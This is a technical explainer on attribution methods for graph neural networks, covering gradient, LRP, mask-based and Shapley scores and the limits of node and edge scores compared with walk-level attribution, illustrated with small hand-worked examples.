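# Node, edge and walk attribution in graph neural networks

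## How a graph neural network computes, and what an attribution scores

A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge means one paper cites the other. The output may be a label for the whole graph (does this molecule cause mutations?), a label for one node (which field does this paper belong to?) or an estimate of whether two nodes should be joined by an edge.

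A trained network's output doesn't include an explanation of its prediction. Explanation methods try to provide one by scoring parts of the input graph by how much they contribute to a single prediction. Most score individual nodes or edges. A smaller group scores the routes that information takes through the network, or sets of nodes that act together. These finer scores take more computation and are harder to draw and check. The meaning of any of these scores depends on how the network computes.

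### From graph to prediction

Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) sorted the 2,708 documents of one citation network into seven classes, and each document's features were 1,433 numbers that recorded its words. The features of all n nodes, stacked one row per node, form a matrix H₀.

The edges go into a second matrix, the adjacency matrix, with n rows and n columns. It has a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling add 1 to each diagonal entry, which gives each node a self-connection, an edge from the node to itself. Without self-connections, a node's new features would come only from its neighbours. The resulting matrix, after any rescaling, is Λ.

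The network then works in layers, and each layer has two steps:

- Aggregate: Z = ΛH. Each node adds up the current features of its neighbours and itself, weighted by the entries of Λ.
- Combine: H_new = C(Z). A small neural network C, the same for every node, turns each node's sum into its new features.

In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), C multiplies the sum by a matrix of learned weights and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. After the last layer, a readout turns the node features into the prediction, for instance by adding them over all nodes.

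Aggregating and combining make up one step of message passing, in which each node updates its features from those of its neighbours. The name comes from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017), which showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme. In this scheme, a learned function computes the message along an edge from the features of the nodes at both ends and the features of the edge, such as the type of a chemical bond. Each node sums its incoming messages, and another function updates its state. The readout must give the same result whatever order the nodes are listed in, since the atoms in a molecule have no natural order. Z = ΛH is the simple case in which the message is the neighbour's features times a fixed number. In attention-based networks, that number is learned and depends on the features, so the same edge can have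 a different weight in each layer.

A chain of three nodes, A, B and C, is small enough to work through by hand. A has an edge to B, B has an edge to C, and each node has a self-connection. Every edge weight and parameter is 1, each node has a single feature, and the readout is a sum.

| Node | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 |
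| C | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The output is 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. No sum is negative, so a ReLU after each layer would change nothing. A real GCN would also rescale Λ by dividing each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' connection counts. The 1 between A and B would become 1/√(2·3), about 0.41. We omit this step to keep the numbers whole.

### The graph enters at every layer

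In most neural networks the input goes in at the first layer and the wiring stays the same from one input to the next. In a graph neural network the input graph is the wiring. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, the paper that introduced a method for scoring walks called GNN-LRP, write the whole network with T layers as

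f(Λ; H₀) = g(H_T(Λ, H_{T−1}(Λ, … H₁(Λ, H₀)))),

where g is the readout. The node features H₀ occur once, at the innermost place. Λ occurs T times.

This changes how the output responds to an edge. In the chain, let the edge between A and B have weight w in both directions, and leave everything else as it was. Layer 1 now gives 1, w + 2 and 2. Layer 2 gives 1 + w(w + 2) at A, 2w + 4 at B and w + 4 at C, and the output is

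w² + 5w + 9.

At w = 1 this is 15, and at w = 0, which removes the edge, it is 9. The weight is squared because a message can use the edge twice, going from A to B in layer 1 and back to A in layer 2. The output is linear in the features, however, so doubling all three doubles the output.

If every entry of Λ varies instead of just one, each term of the chain's output is a feature times exactly two entries of Λ, one for each layer. Schnake and colleagues prove more generally that the output splits completely into terms that each contain T edge weights when the combine steps and the readout are piecewise linear and scaling their inputs by a positive number scales their outputs by the same number. ReLU layers without bias terms behave this way. Most trained networks, however, add constants called bias terms before the ReLU, which break the scaling condition, so the exact split is an idealisation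 for many real networks.

### The unrolled network

These products of edge weights are easier to see in a drawing. The first column lists the nodes A, B and C, and two more columns to its right repeat them for the states after layer 1 and layer 2. A line connects two node copies in neighbouring columns wherever Λ has a nonzero entry. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network with nine node copies and the same pattern of lines in both gaps. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, unfold a three-node graph this way and then treat the result as a standard network.

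Each line in this drawing is a layer edge, meaning one edge of the graph as used in one particular layer. The term comes from *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), which counts |E| × T layer edges for a graph with |E| directed edges and a network with T layers. The chain has seven directed edges (three self-connections, and two directions for each of A–B and B–C), so its two layers give fourteen layer edges. The same graph edge can matter more in one layer than in another. Cutting A–B in both directions lowers the chain's output from 15 to 12 if the cut is made only in layer 1, and from 15 to 11 if it is made only in layer 2.

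A walk is a route through the drawing from the left column to the right one. It has one node per column, and a layer edge connects each node to the next. In the chain, A→B→C is a walk, and so is A→A→B, which stays at A in layer 1 and moves to B in layer 2. Gui and colleagues call a walk a message flow.

Every walk in a network with T layers has exactly T steps, because each layer moves information across exactly one layer edge. Information from a node fewer than T edges away still takes T steps to arrive, and the spare steps can follow self-connections or go back and forth between nodes. Information from a node more than T edges away does not arrive. Much of the difficulty of scoring walks comes from how quickly their number grows with the number of layers. The two-layer chain has 17 walks, and it would have 41 with three layers and 99 with four, while the number of layer edges would only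 go from 14 to 21 to 28.

For a prediction about a single node, only the walks that end at that node matter. In the chain, seven of the 17 walks end at B, five at A and five at C. Traced backwards from the node, these walks form a computation tree. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such a tree to show how unevenly a network uses the nodes and edges of its graph. Its example is a two-layer network on a synthetic dataset about the spread of an infection. In the tree for target node 27, the edge from node 40 to node 27 occurs twice, and node 40 occurs three times. Node 70, which is two steps from the target, occurs only once, at the outermost level.

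In a realistic network each node carries many numbers, so every node copy in the drawing is a group of neurons, and a walk can go from neuron to neuron as well as from node to node. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, distinguish the two levels because many neuron-level walks with low scores may add up to a node-level walk with a high score. "Walk" without a qualifier means a node-level walk.

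Dropping the order of the steps turns a walk into a bag of edges, which lists the walk's edges with repetition. If the edge between A and B counts as the same edge in both directions, A→A→B and B→A→A have the same bag, since both consist of that edge and A's self-connection. The bag does not record that the information moved between nodes in layer 2 for A→A→B and in layer 1 for B→A→A. With edges counted this way, the chain's 17 walks fall into 10 bags. Schnake and colleagues point out that one can always get the scores of bags by adding up the scores of their walks. One cannot recover the scores of the walks from the scores of the bags.

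### Attribution, relevance and conservation

An attribution divides one prediction into scores for parts of the input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from causal claims and from the broader category of explanation, which also includes rules, comparisons with example cases and counterfactuals (changes to the input that would have changed the prediction). In the chain, intervening on the network by cutting the edge A–B lowers the output by 6. A method that divides up the 15 need not give that edge a score of 6, and neither number shows what the edge does in the world that the graph describes.

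The score that a part receives is its relevance. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat positive relevance as evidence for the predicted class and negative relevance as evidence against it. They worked on images, so their parts were pixels. In a graph, the parts can be nodes, edges, layer edges, walks or sets of nodes, and much of the difference between methods is in which of these they score.

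Conservation is the property that the scores add up to the model's output. Bach and colleagues require the relevance in each layer to have the same total as in the layer above, up to the output itself. *Integrated gradients*, a method for networks in general, satisfies a similar property called completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines completeness to mean that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a baseline input, such as a black image. The two properties are the same when the baseline's output is zero, as it is in the chain with all features set to 0.

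Conservation gives the scores a common unit. If the output is 15 and a part has relevance 3, that part accounts for a fifth of the prediction, and the scores of several parts can be added on the same scale. Conservation does not make the scores right, because different sets of scores can satisfy it. Giving each of the chain's nodes 5 conserves the output, and so does giving all 15 to node A. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, whose output is a sum of terms. Suppose the terms are 3 and −1, so the output is 2. A rule that divides the 2 in proportion to the sizes of the terms, ignoring signs, gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to the output, but the input that lowered it now appears to support it. Scoring each term by its own value gives 3 and −1, which also add up to 2 and are far more plausible.

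So every method needs a further rule to choose among the divisions that satisfy conservation, and the choice matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions. This holds for graphs at least as much as for images, since on a graph one must also choose which parts to score.

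### What "higher-order" means

Xiong and colleagues call single nodes and edges lower-order features. A higher-order attribution scores several nodes or edges jointly, as a walk, a bag of edges or a set of nodes. Before this idea was applied to graphs, researchers had used second derivatives to score pairs of inputs in ordinary neural networks.

The chain contains a joint effect of this kind. Cutting A–B in layer 1 lowers the output by 3, cutting it in layer 2 lowers it by 4, and cutting it in both lowers it by 6. The separate reductions add up to 7 because both include the 1 contributed by the walk A→B→A, which needs the edge in both layers. Since this contribution depends on both layer edges, any score for one of them alone must include it, omit it or split it by some convention. GNN-LRP instead gives each walk its own share of the output.

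Higher-order graph neural networks are a family of architectures that change what a network can compute, whereas a higher-order attribution leaves the network unchanged. Schnake and colleagues applied theirs to standard architectures such as the GCN. Ordinary message passing cannot distinguish certain graphs, including some pairs in which one graph contains triangles and the other has none, although every node's immediate neighbourhood looks the same. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (2018) addresses this with networks that pass messages between subgraphs instead of single nodes. Other designs change the data so that a link can join more than two nodes. Three people who wrote one paper together then look different from three who wrote separate papers in pairs. Besta, Scheidl and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks*, analysed more than 100 such schemes and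 found that "higher-order" was used for so many different things that the models were hard to compare.

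## How node and edge methods assign scores, and why most methods stop there

Methods that score nodes or edges take one of two approaches. Some run the trained network once and trace its output back to the input, either by taking derivatives or by dividing the output into shares layer by layer. Others weaken or remove edges and look for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. Many of these scores can be calculated by hand for the three-node chain A–B–C, which has features 1, 0 and 2 and output 15.

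### Node scores from gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a node's features measures how quickly the output changes when those features change slightly. Raising A's feature by 1 raises the chain's output by 5, because five walks start at A and each adds the feature to the output once. The gradient is 7 at B and 5 at C. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) draws such gradients as heat maps over molecules and over scene graphs, whose nodes are objects in a photograph and whose edges are relations between those objects. The paper sets negative gradients to zero and combines the rest into one number per node.

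A gradient measures sensitivity and doesn't divide the output among the nodes. B has the largest gradient in the chain even though its feature is 0. Gradient times input multiplies each feature by its gradient and adds the products for each node. The chain's nodes get 5 × 1 = 5, 7 × 0 = 0 and 5 × 2 = 10, for a total of 15.

The scores add up to the output because the chain is linear in its features. Trained networks rarely are, and then the gradient at a single point can mislead. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. If the feature's actual value is 2, the gradient there is 0, so gradient times input gives nothing to a feature that accounts for the whole output. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

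IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

With a baseline of 0, the average gradient in this example is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full output. In the chain, the gradient is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients with the same baseline again gives 5, 0 and 10.

Choosing the baseline is difficult because a molecule has no obvious blank version, as a photograph does in a black image. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, used a null graph, which has the same nodes and edges as the input but marks every atom and bond type as "unspecified". A network not trained on such graphs could respond to them in any way, so they added null graphs to the training data and labelled them positive or negative at random, to train the network to treat them as neutral. This option isn't available for explaining a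 network that is already trained.

Class activation mapping (CAM), another method that Pope and colleagues adapted from image networks, multiplies each node's state after the last layer by the final classifier's weights. In the chain these weights are all 1, so the scores are the final states, 4, 6 and 5. CAM only works if the network averages or adds up its node states directly before the classifier. A variant, Grad-CAM, replaces the classifier's weights with averaged gradients, which removes this restriction and allows scores from earlier layers. By the last layer, however, message passing has mixed the nodes' information. The heat map colours B, even though B's final state of 6 comes entirely from the features of A and C.

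### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also scores the initial features, but it works backward one layer at a time. In the chain, LRP first divides the output of 15 among the nodes according to their final states, giving A 4, B 6 and C 5. It then divides each node's share among the nodes that sent it messages, in proportion to what each one sent. A's 4 came from A (1) and B (3), B's 6 came from A (1), B (3) and C (2), and C's 5 came from B (3) and C (2). After this step, A has 2, B has 9 and C has 4. Repeating the step moves B's 9 to A (3) and C (6), so the final scores are 5 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C.

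*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) lists *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) among the works that brought LRP to graph networks. Pope and colleagues used a similar backward pass called excitation backpropagation. It starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen class and divides it only among inputs with positive weights, so the heat map can't show evidence against the class. The chain's nodes would get ⅓, 0 and ⅔.

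| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| CAM | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

B ranks first under two of these scores and last under the others. Its score of zero means that B's own feature contributed nothing, but deleting the node would still lower the output from 15 to 3, because most of what A and C contribute passes through B.

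LRP gives the same result as gradient times input here only because the chain is so simple. In general, its scores depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give an example of two networks that return the same output for every input, yet LRP assigns different relevance to the same edge in each. Integrated gradients would give both networks the same scores, since it uses only the gradients of the function.

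### Edge scores from gradients

The same calculations work for edges if the edge weights are treated as inputs. Gradient times input gives 7 to the edge A–B (both directions together), 11 to B–C, and 3, 3 and 6 to the self-connections of A, B and C. The total is 30, twice the output, because every walk in a two-layer network uses two edge weights and its contribution is counted once for each. A three-layer network of this kind would count each contribution three times.

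Integrated gradients removes the double counting. If all edge weights increase together from 0 to 1, the scores are half as large: 3.5 for A–B, 5.5 for B–C, and 1.5, 1.5 and 3 for the self-connections. These add up to 15. In effect, the method splits each walk's contribution equally between its two steps. Removing A–B lowers the output by 6, so the edge's importance is 7, 3.5 or 6 depending on the method.

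Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that integrated gradients can underrate long routes in networks with several layers. Edges in the upper layers, while only partly present, weaken the gradient that reaches edges in the lower layers. In a three-layer question-answering network, the method gave only 11.3% of its total attribution to the bottom layer. Yet removing the bottom layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for removing the top layer's.

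### GNNExplainer: one mask for each prediction

A mask is a set of weights that multiply parts of the input. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a comparative study, distinguishes hard masks, whose weights are 0 or 1, from soft masks, whose weights can be anything in between. A threshold turns a soft mask into a hard one.

GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced in *GNNExplainer*, learns a soft mask over edges. It takes a trained network, a graph and one prediction, and its stated goal is a small subgraph S, together with the features of its nodes, that maximises the mutual information

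I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S).

Y is the predicted label, and the entropy H measures how uncertain the prediction is. The first term is constant because the network doesn't change. Maximising the expression therefore means finding the subgraph on which the network's prediction is most certain.

A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so Ying and colleagues let each edge be partly present. They give each edge a number, map it to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and multiply the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix by the result. These multipliers form a mask. Gradient descent adjusts the underlying numbers to make the original label as probable as possible. One penalty grows with the sum of the mask, which favours small explanations. Another penalises values near ½, which pushes the mask towards 0 or 1. A second mask can select node features in the same way. At the end, the method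 removes edges below a threshold, and the rest form the explanation.

The step from whole subgraphs to fractional edges relies on a bound that requires a convex objective. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the objective isn't convex for neural networks, but justify the step by the good explanations they obtained in practice.

A mask value also doesn't measure an edge's share of the output. With weight w on the edge A–B, the chain's output is w² + 5w + 9. Suppose a simplified objective subtracts a penalty of λw from this output. The best w is then 1 if λ is below 6 and 0 if λ is above 6. The mask value therefore depends on whether the edge adds more to the output than the penalty subtracts, and the user chooses λ.

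Soft masks can also produce graphs unlike those the network was trained on. At w = ½, the chain's output of 11.75 is the network's response to a graph with half an edge. If the network was trained only on whole edges, that response may not reflect how it handles the original graph. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, calls this the "introduced evidence" problem and concludes that GNNExplainer can't avoid it, because its penalties encourage a hard mask without ensuring one. Small mask values can also mislead, because an edge with a value of 0.05 looks unimportant but still carries a weak signal that later layers may amplify.

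Hard masks avoid the problem but make gradient descent impossible, since their values can't change gradually from 0 to 1. The survey's example is ZORRO, which selects nodes and features one at a time with a greedy algorithm. Such an algorithm can miss two nodes that matter only in combination.

### PGExplainer: a network that predicts the mask

GNNExplainer runs a new search for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) replaces these searches with PGExplainer, a second neural network trained once on many predictions. For each edge, PGExplainer takes the final representations of the edge's two nodes and returns a number ω. If the prediction is about a particular node, it also takes that node's representation, since an edge may matter for one node's label but not for another's.

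The number ω controls how likely the edge is to be part of the explanation. During training, the method draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and gives the edge the weight

ê = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is called the temperature. Lower temperatures push the weight towards 0 or 1. With ω = 2 and ε = ½, for instance, the weight is 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = ½. The graph network then makes a prediction from the reweighted graph, and training adjusts the second network until these predictions match the original ones. Penalties on size and entropy apply here too. The output is a ranking of the edges, and the user keeps the top few.

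For a new graph, PGExplainer only has to run the second network once per edge. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting the time needed to train PGExplainer.

This method assumes that each edge is in or out independently of the others, so it can't express that a good explanation needs exactly one of two edges that offer alternative routes for the same information. If each edge has a probability of ½, a quarter of the samples contain both and another quarter contain neither. Luo and colleagues propose a penalty that favours connected explanations, which would link the choices for neighbouring edges, but they left it out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair.

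Surveys differ on whether PGExplainer solves the problem of soft masks. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* says its masks are approximately discrete and largely reduce the problem of introduced evidence. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) says the masks are still soft. Both descriptions are accurate, because the weights cluster near 0 and 1 at low temperatures but never reach either value.

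### GraphMask: one decision per edge and layer

Both of these methods give an edge the same mask value in every layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues wanted to know at which layer a network uses an edge, so their method, GraphMask, has a separate gate z for each layer edge. If m is the message along an edge in one layer, GraphMask replaces it with

z·m + (1 − z)·b,

where b is a baseline message that the method learns for that layer. An open gate (z = 1) leaves the message as it was. A closed gate (z = 0) substitutes b, so the receiving node still has the same number of neighbours. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this over deletion because a network trained on well-connected nodes can become unstable when most of their edges disappear. A closed gate therefore shows that the network didn't need the content of the message. It could still have needed the edge to be there.

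A small neural network computes a gate for each message from the message itself and the states of the two nodes it connects. Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the masked network's output within a set tolerance of the original output. The gates come from a probability distribution that can produce exact zeros, which remove messages completely, and still allows gradient descent. The result is one subgraph for each layer.

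Schlichtkrull and colleagues also wanted to avoid what they call hindsight bias. A search that uses the final prediction can find a small subgraph that produces it, even if the network used much more of the graph. They tested this with a network that must count every edge of two colours in a star-shaped graph to determine whether the first colour has more edges than the second. But if the first colour does have more, a single edge of that colour produces the same answer.

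GNNExplainer produced this kind of shortcut. Every edge it kept was relevant, but it kept only 16.8% of the relevant edges. A version of GraphMask that optimised its gates separately for each graph kept 26.2%. The standard version, which learns one rule for all graphs and applies it without access to the prediction, kept all the relevant edges, and 98.8% of the edges it kept were relevant. The task suits GraphMask because it needs only one layer and has a known answer, but the results show that an explanation can preserve a prediction and still misdescribe how the network made it.

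On the question-answering network, GraphMask kept 27% of the layer edges and changed accuracy by 0.4%. The nodes in its graphs are mentions of people, places and things in a set of documents, and one type of edge joins mentions that have no other relation. GraphMask kept many of these edges in the first layer and none in the next two. A single score per edge would not show this difference between layers.

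GraphMask doesn't divide the output among the edges, so its results don't measure how much each edge contributed. They also leave some routes uncertain. If the gate from A to B is open in layer 1 and the gate from B to C is open in layer 2, C may have used A's information, passed on through B, or only information that B already had.

### Why most methods stop at nodes and edges

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* sorts explanation methods into those that return edge masks and those that return node masks, and adds that a few also explain node features. The papers on these methods give some of the reasons for scoring nodes and edges.

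The main reason most methods stop at nodes and edges is the number of possible explanations. Ying and colleagues wanted to find a subgraph but used edge weights because the number of subgraphs grows exponentially. Luo and colleagues give the same reason, noting that a graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs. Their mutagenicity dataset has 4,337 molecules with 266,894 edges, or about 62 per molecule. An edge mask for an average molecule needs 62 numbers, while 62 edges have more than 10¹⁸ subsets. Schlichtkrull and colleagues likewise rejected methods that divide the output between one set of edges and the rest, because their graphs had thousands of edges. The number of subsets is a strong reason not to search through them, but a weaker reason not to score walks, since a shallow network on a small graph may have few enough walks to list.

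Ying and colleagues were also aware that edge weights leave out joint effects. They note that an edge sometimes matters only when another path completes a cycle with it, and that a simple sum of separate contributions can't capture this.

Other reasons are inferences from how researchers build, display and test their methods. One is that node scoring carried over from image networks. Pope and colleagues adapted existing methods from those networks, and they describe an image as a lattice-shaped graph whose nodes are pixels, so a method that scored pixels became one that scores nodes.

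Another reason is that node and edge scores are easy to draw. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues describe attributions as heat maps laid over the original data, and on a graph this takes one colour per node or edge. Walks overlap, so many would have to share the same line. Schlichtkrull and colleagues still regard paths as one of the most natural ways to show how a graph network reasons. They argue for yes-or-no gates partly because important paths are hard to extract from continuous edge scores.

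Nodes and edges are also units that a researcher can delete. Luo and colleagues reason that an edge is important if removing it changes the prediction dramatically. Pope and colleagues test their heat maps by hiding high-scoring nodes. A single walk is harder to remove, because cutting the first step of A→B→A in the chain also cuts A→B→B and A→B→C. However, *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) notes that the output may change after a deletion simply because the network never saw such a damaged graph in training.

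Finally, the usual benchmarks favor node and edge scores. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers attach a small pattern, or motif, to a larger random graph, train a network on labels that depend on the motif, and check whether an explanation finds it. Ying et al. and Luo et al. treat the motif's edges as the correct answer and grade edge scores against them. A method that scores walks must combine those scores into edge scores before it can be graded this way.

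Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues define the correct attributions on nodes, so they split each edge's score equally between the two nodes it connects. Doing this with the chain's integrated gradients for edges, and giving each self-connection's full score to its own node, would give A 3.25, C 5.75 and B 6, whereas scoring the features directly gave B 0.

### Units in recent work

Some work from 2025 and 2026 still scores nodes and their features. An ecological study, *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025), uses gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method GraphSVX. GraphSVX can score both nodes and features, but the study keeps only the feature scores because the goal is to measure how much each environmental variable matters.

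*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) presents APEX, which gives each node a positive or negative score, and contrasts it with the many mask-based and subgraph-based methods whose scores can't be negative. In a mask, an edge that counts against the prediction and an edge that has no effect on it may both end up near 0.

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) scores input features for a whole class instead of a single prediction. It picks ten of the class's nodes that differ as much as possible in the network's internal representation, computes integrated gradients for each, and averages the absolute values. To test it, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature that matched one class 95% of the time and retrained the network. GRAFT ranked this feature among the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset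 and network, and first in nine. The feature also appeared in the profiles of other classes, including all four other classes in one dataset.

Sahoo and Mishra claim that the scores in a class profile add up to the average difference between the network's outputs and its output for a blank input. This is true of the signed scores, but GRAFT averages their absolute values, for which the claim is false unless every score is positive. If two features score 3 and −1, the output has changed by 2, but their absolute values add up to 4.

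## What node and edge scores cannot express

Gui and colleagues use a traffic jam to show what edge scores leave out. In their graph, nodes are intersections and edges are roads. Roads from v1 and v5 lead into a congested intersection, v2, and roads to v3 and v4 lead out of it. An edge-based explanation marks all four roads as causes of the jam. A planner who wants to relieve it with an overpass also needs to know which routes cars take through v2, because an overpass takes cars from one particular road to another. An overpass from v1 should lead to v3 or v4 depending on where the cars from v1 are heading, but the edge scores are the same in both cases.

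### Two models with the same edge scores

A constructed example makes the problem exact. Let λ12 be the weight of the road from v1 to v2, and name the other weights in the same way. Every weight is 1. Two models compute different functions of these weights:

- Model 1: f = λ12·λ23 + λ52·λ24
- Model 2: f = λ12·λ24 + λ52·λ23

In model 1, the signal from v1 continues to v3 and the signal from v5 continues to v4. In model 2, the signal from v1 continues to v4 and the signal from v5 continues to v3. Both models output 2. A graph network could compute either function if v2 kept the two signals in separate features and v3 and v4 each responded to only one of them.

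The gradient with respect to λ12 is λ23 in model 1 and λ24 in model 2, and both equal 1. The other three edges also have a gradient of 1 in both models. Deleting any single edge removes one of the two products, so the output always falls by 1.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives the same result. An edge's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that edge is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the edges one at a time. Adding edge 12 raises the output by 1 if its partner is already present and by 0 if not. The partner comes first in half of the orders, so edge 12 has a Shapley value of ½. All four edges get ½ in both models, and in each model these values add up to the output of 2.

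A different formula won't help if it depends only on the function and gives interchangeable edges equal scores. In either model, swapping any two edges leaves the function unchanged if their partners are swapped too. All four edges must therefore have the same score, which is ½ if the scores add up to the output.

The models do differ when two edges disappear together:

| Edges deleted | Output of model 1 | Output of model 2 |
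|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Any one | 1 | 1 |
| 12 and 23 | 1 | 0 |
| 52 and 24 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 and 24 | 0 | 1 |
| 52 and 23 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 and 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 and 24 | 0 | 0 |

In model 1, edges 12 and 23 belong to the same route, so deleting both leaves the other route intact. In model 2, they belong to different routes, so deleting both breaks both routes. Distinguishing the models therefore requires either a joint intervention like this one or a score for edges 12 and 23 together. One such score is the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂λ12∂λ23, which equals 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. A score for the walk v1→v2→v3 would have the same values.

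Joint interventions don't help, however, if a method averages their results into one number per edge or node. The Shapley value uses the output for every subset of edges, including the subsets on which the models differ, but the averages are still the same for both models. Node scores have the same problem. With nodes as the players, the Shapley value in both models is ⅔ for v2 and ⅓ for each of the other nodes.

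This also affects recent methods such as *FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ranks "message flows" that are each a single layer edge. The method weakens one message in one layer and records how much the output changes. In the constructed example, all four changes are equal. The method then uses the top-ranked layer edges to select a subgraph, tests groups of its nodes, and combines the results into a Shapley-like score for each node. The group v1, v2 and v3 gives an output of 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, but the node scores are the same for both models, because model 2 is model 1 with v3 and v4 exchanged and those two nodes have equal scores.

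### Different walks, equal sums

The general reason is that edge scores are often sums over walks. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) shows this for linear networks, where the contribution of a layer edge is the product of three factors: the signal reaching the edge's starting node, the effect of the edge itself, and the effect of its end node on the output. The first factor is a sum over all paths leading to the edge, and the last is a sum over all paths leading on from it, so the product is a sum over every walk that uses the edge.

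Different walk scores can have the same sums. In the traffic graph, four walks pass through v2, and for any number t they could have these scores:

| | To v3 | To v4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From v1 | t | 1 − t | 1 |
| From v5 | 1 − t | t | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Setting t = 1 gives model 1, and t = 0 gives model 2. With t = ½, all four walks have equal scores. With t = 2, two walks score 2 and the other two score −1, meaning they count against the prediction. The sum for each edge is 1 in every case, so no calculation can recover t from these sums.

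The more edges a node has, the more its edge scores can leave undetermined about the walks through it. If a edges enter a node and b edges leave it, ab walks pass through the node. The edges provide a + b sums, but one is redundant because the incoming and outgoing edges have the same total. This leaves (a − 1)(b − 1) numbers undetermined, which is 1 for the traffic graph and 16 for an intersection with five roads in and five out. If a node has only one incoming or one outgoing edge, the edge scores determine all the walk scores. This is rare in graphs with self-connections, because each one adds both an incoming and an outgoing edge to its node. The two-layer chain A–B–C from the earlier sections has 17 walk scores, and six numbers would remain undetermined even if each edge had a separate score in each layer.

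Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, calculate edge scores explicitly from such products. Their example expands one entry of a network's output as

10·A11·A12·A23 + 8·A11·A13·A33 + 11·A12·A21·A13,

where A12 is the weight of the edge from node 1 to node 2, and every weight is 1. Each term corresponds to one three-step walk from node 1 to node 3. The method divides each term equally among its edges, so the self-connection A11 gets 10/3 + 8/3 = 6. It would also get 6 if its two terms were 9 and 9, or 18 and 0.

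Lu and colleagues justify the equal split by pointing out that a product becomes zero when any of its edges is missing, so each edge is equally essential. This divides the credit fairly, but it makes each edge's share depend on the other edges in the product, and the score doesn't show which edges those are.

Gui and colleagues make a similar point about Shapley values. They note that edge values can equal sums of finer-grained values for flows, so comparing the two as edge scores would be uninteresting.

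In a linear network, only edges in different layers can interact. He and colleagues prove that removing any set of edges from one layer changes the output by exactly the sum of the edges' separate contributions. Deleting edges 12 and 52 therefore has the same effect in both constructed models, because both edges carry messages in the first layer.

Nonlinear networks can also have interactions between edges in the same layer. Suppose the output is ReLU(λ12 + λ52 − 1), which is 1 when both edges are present and 0 when either is missing. No walk contains both edges, because a walk uses only one edge per layer. Walk scores therefore don't isolate this effect either, and a score for the pair of edges is needed.

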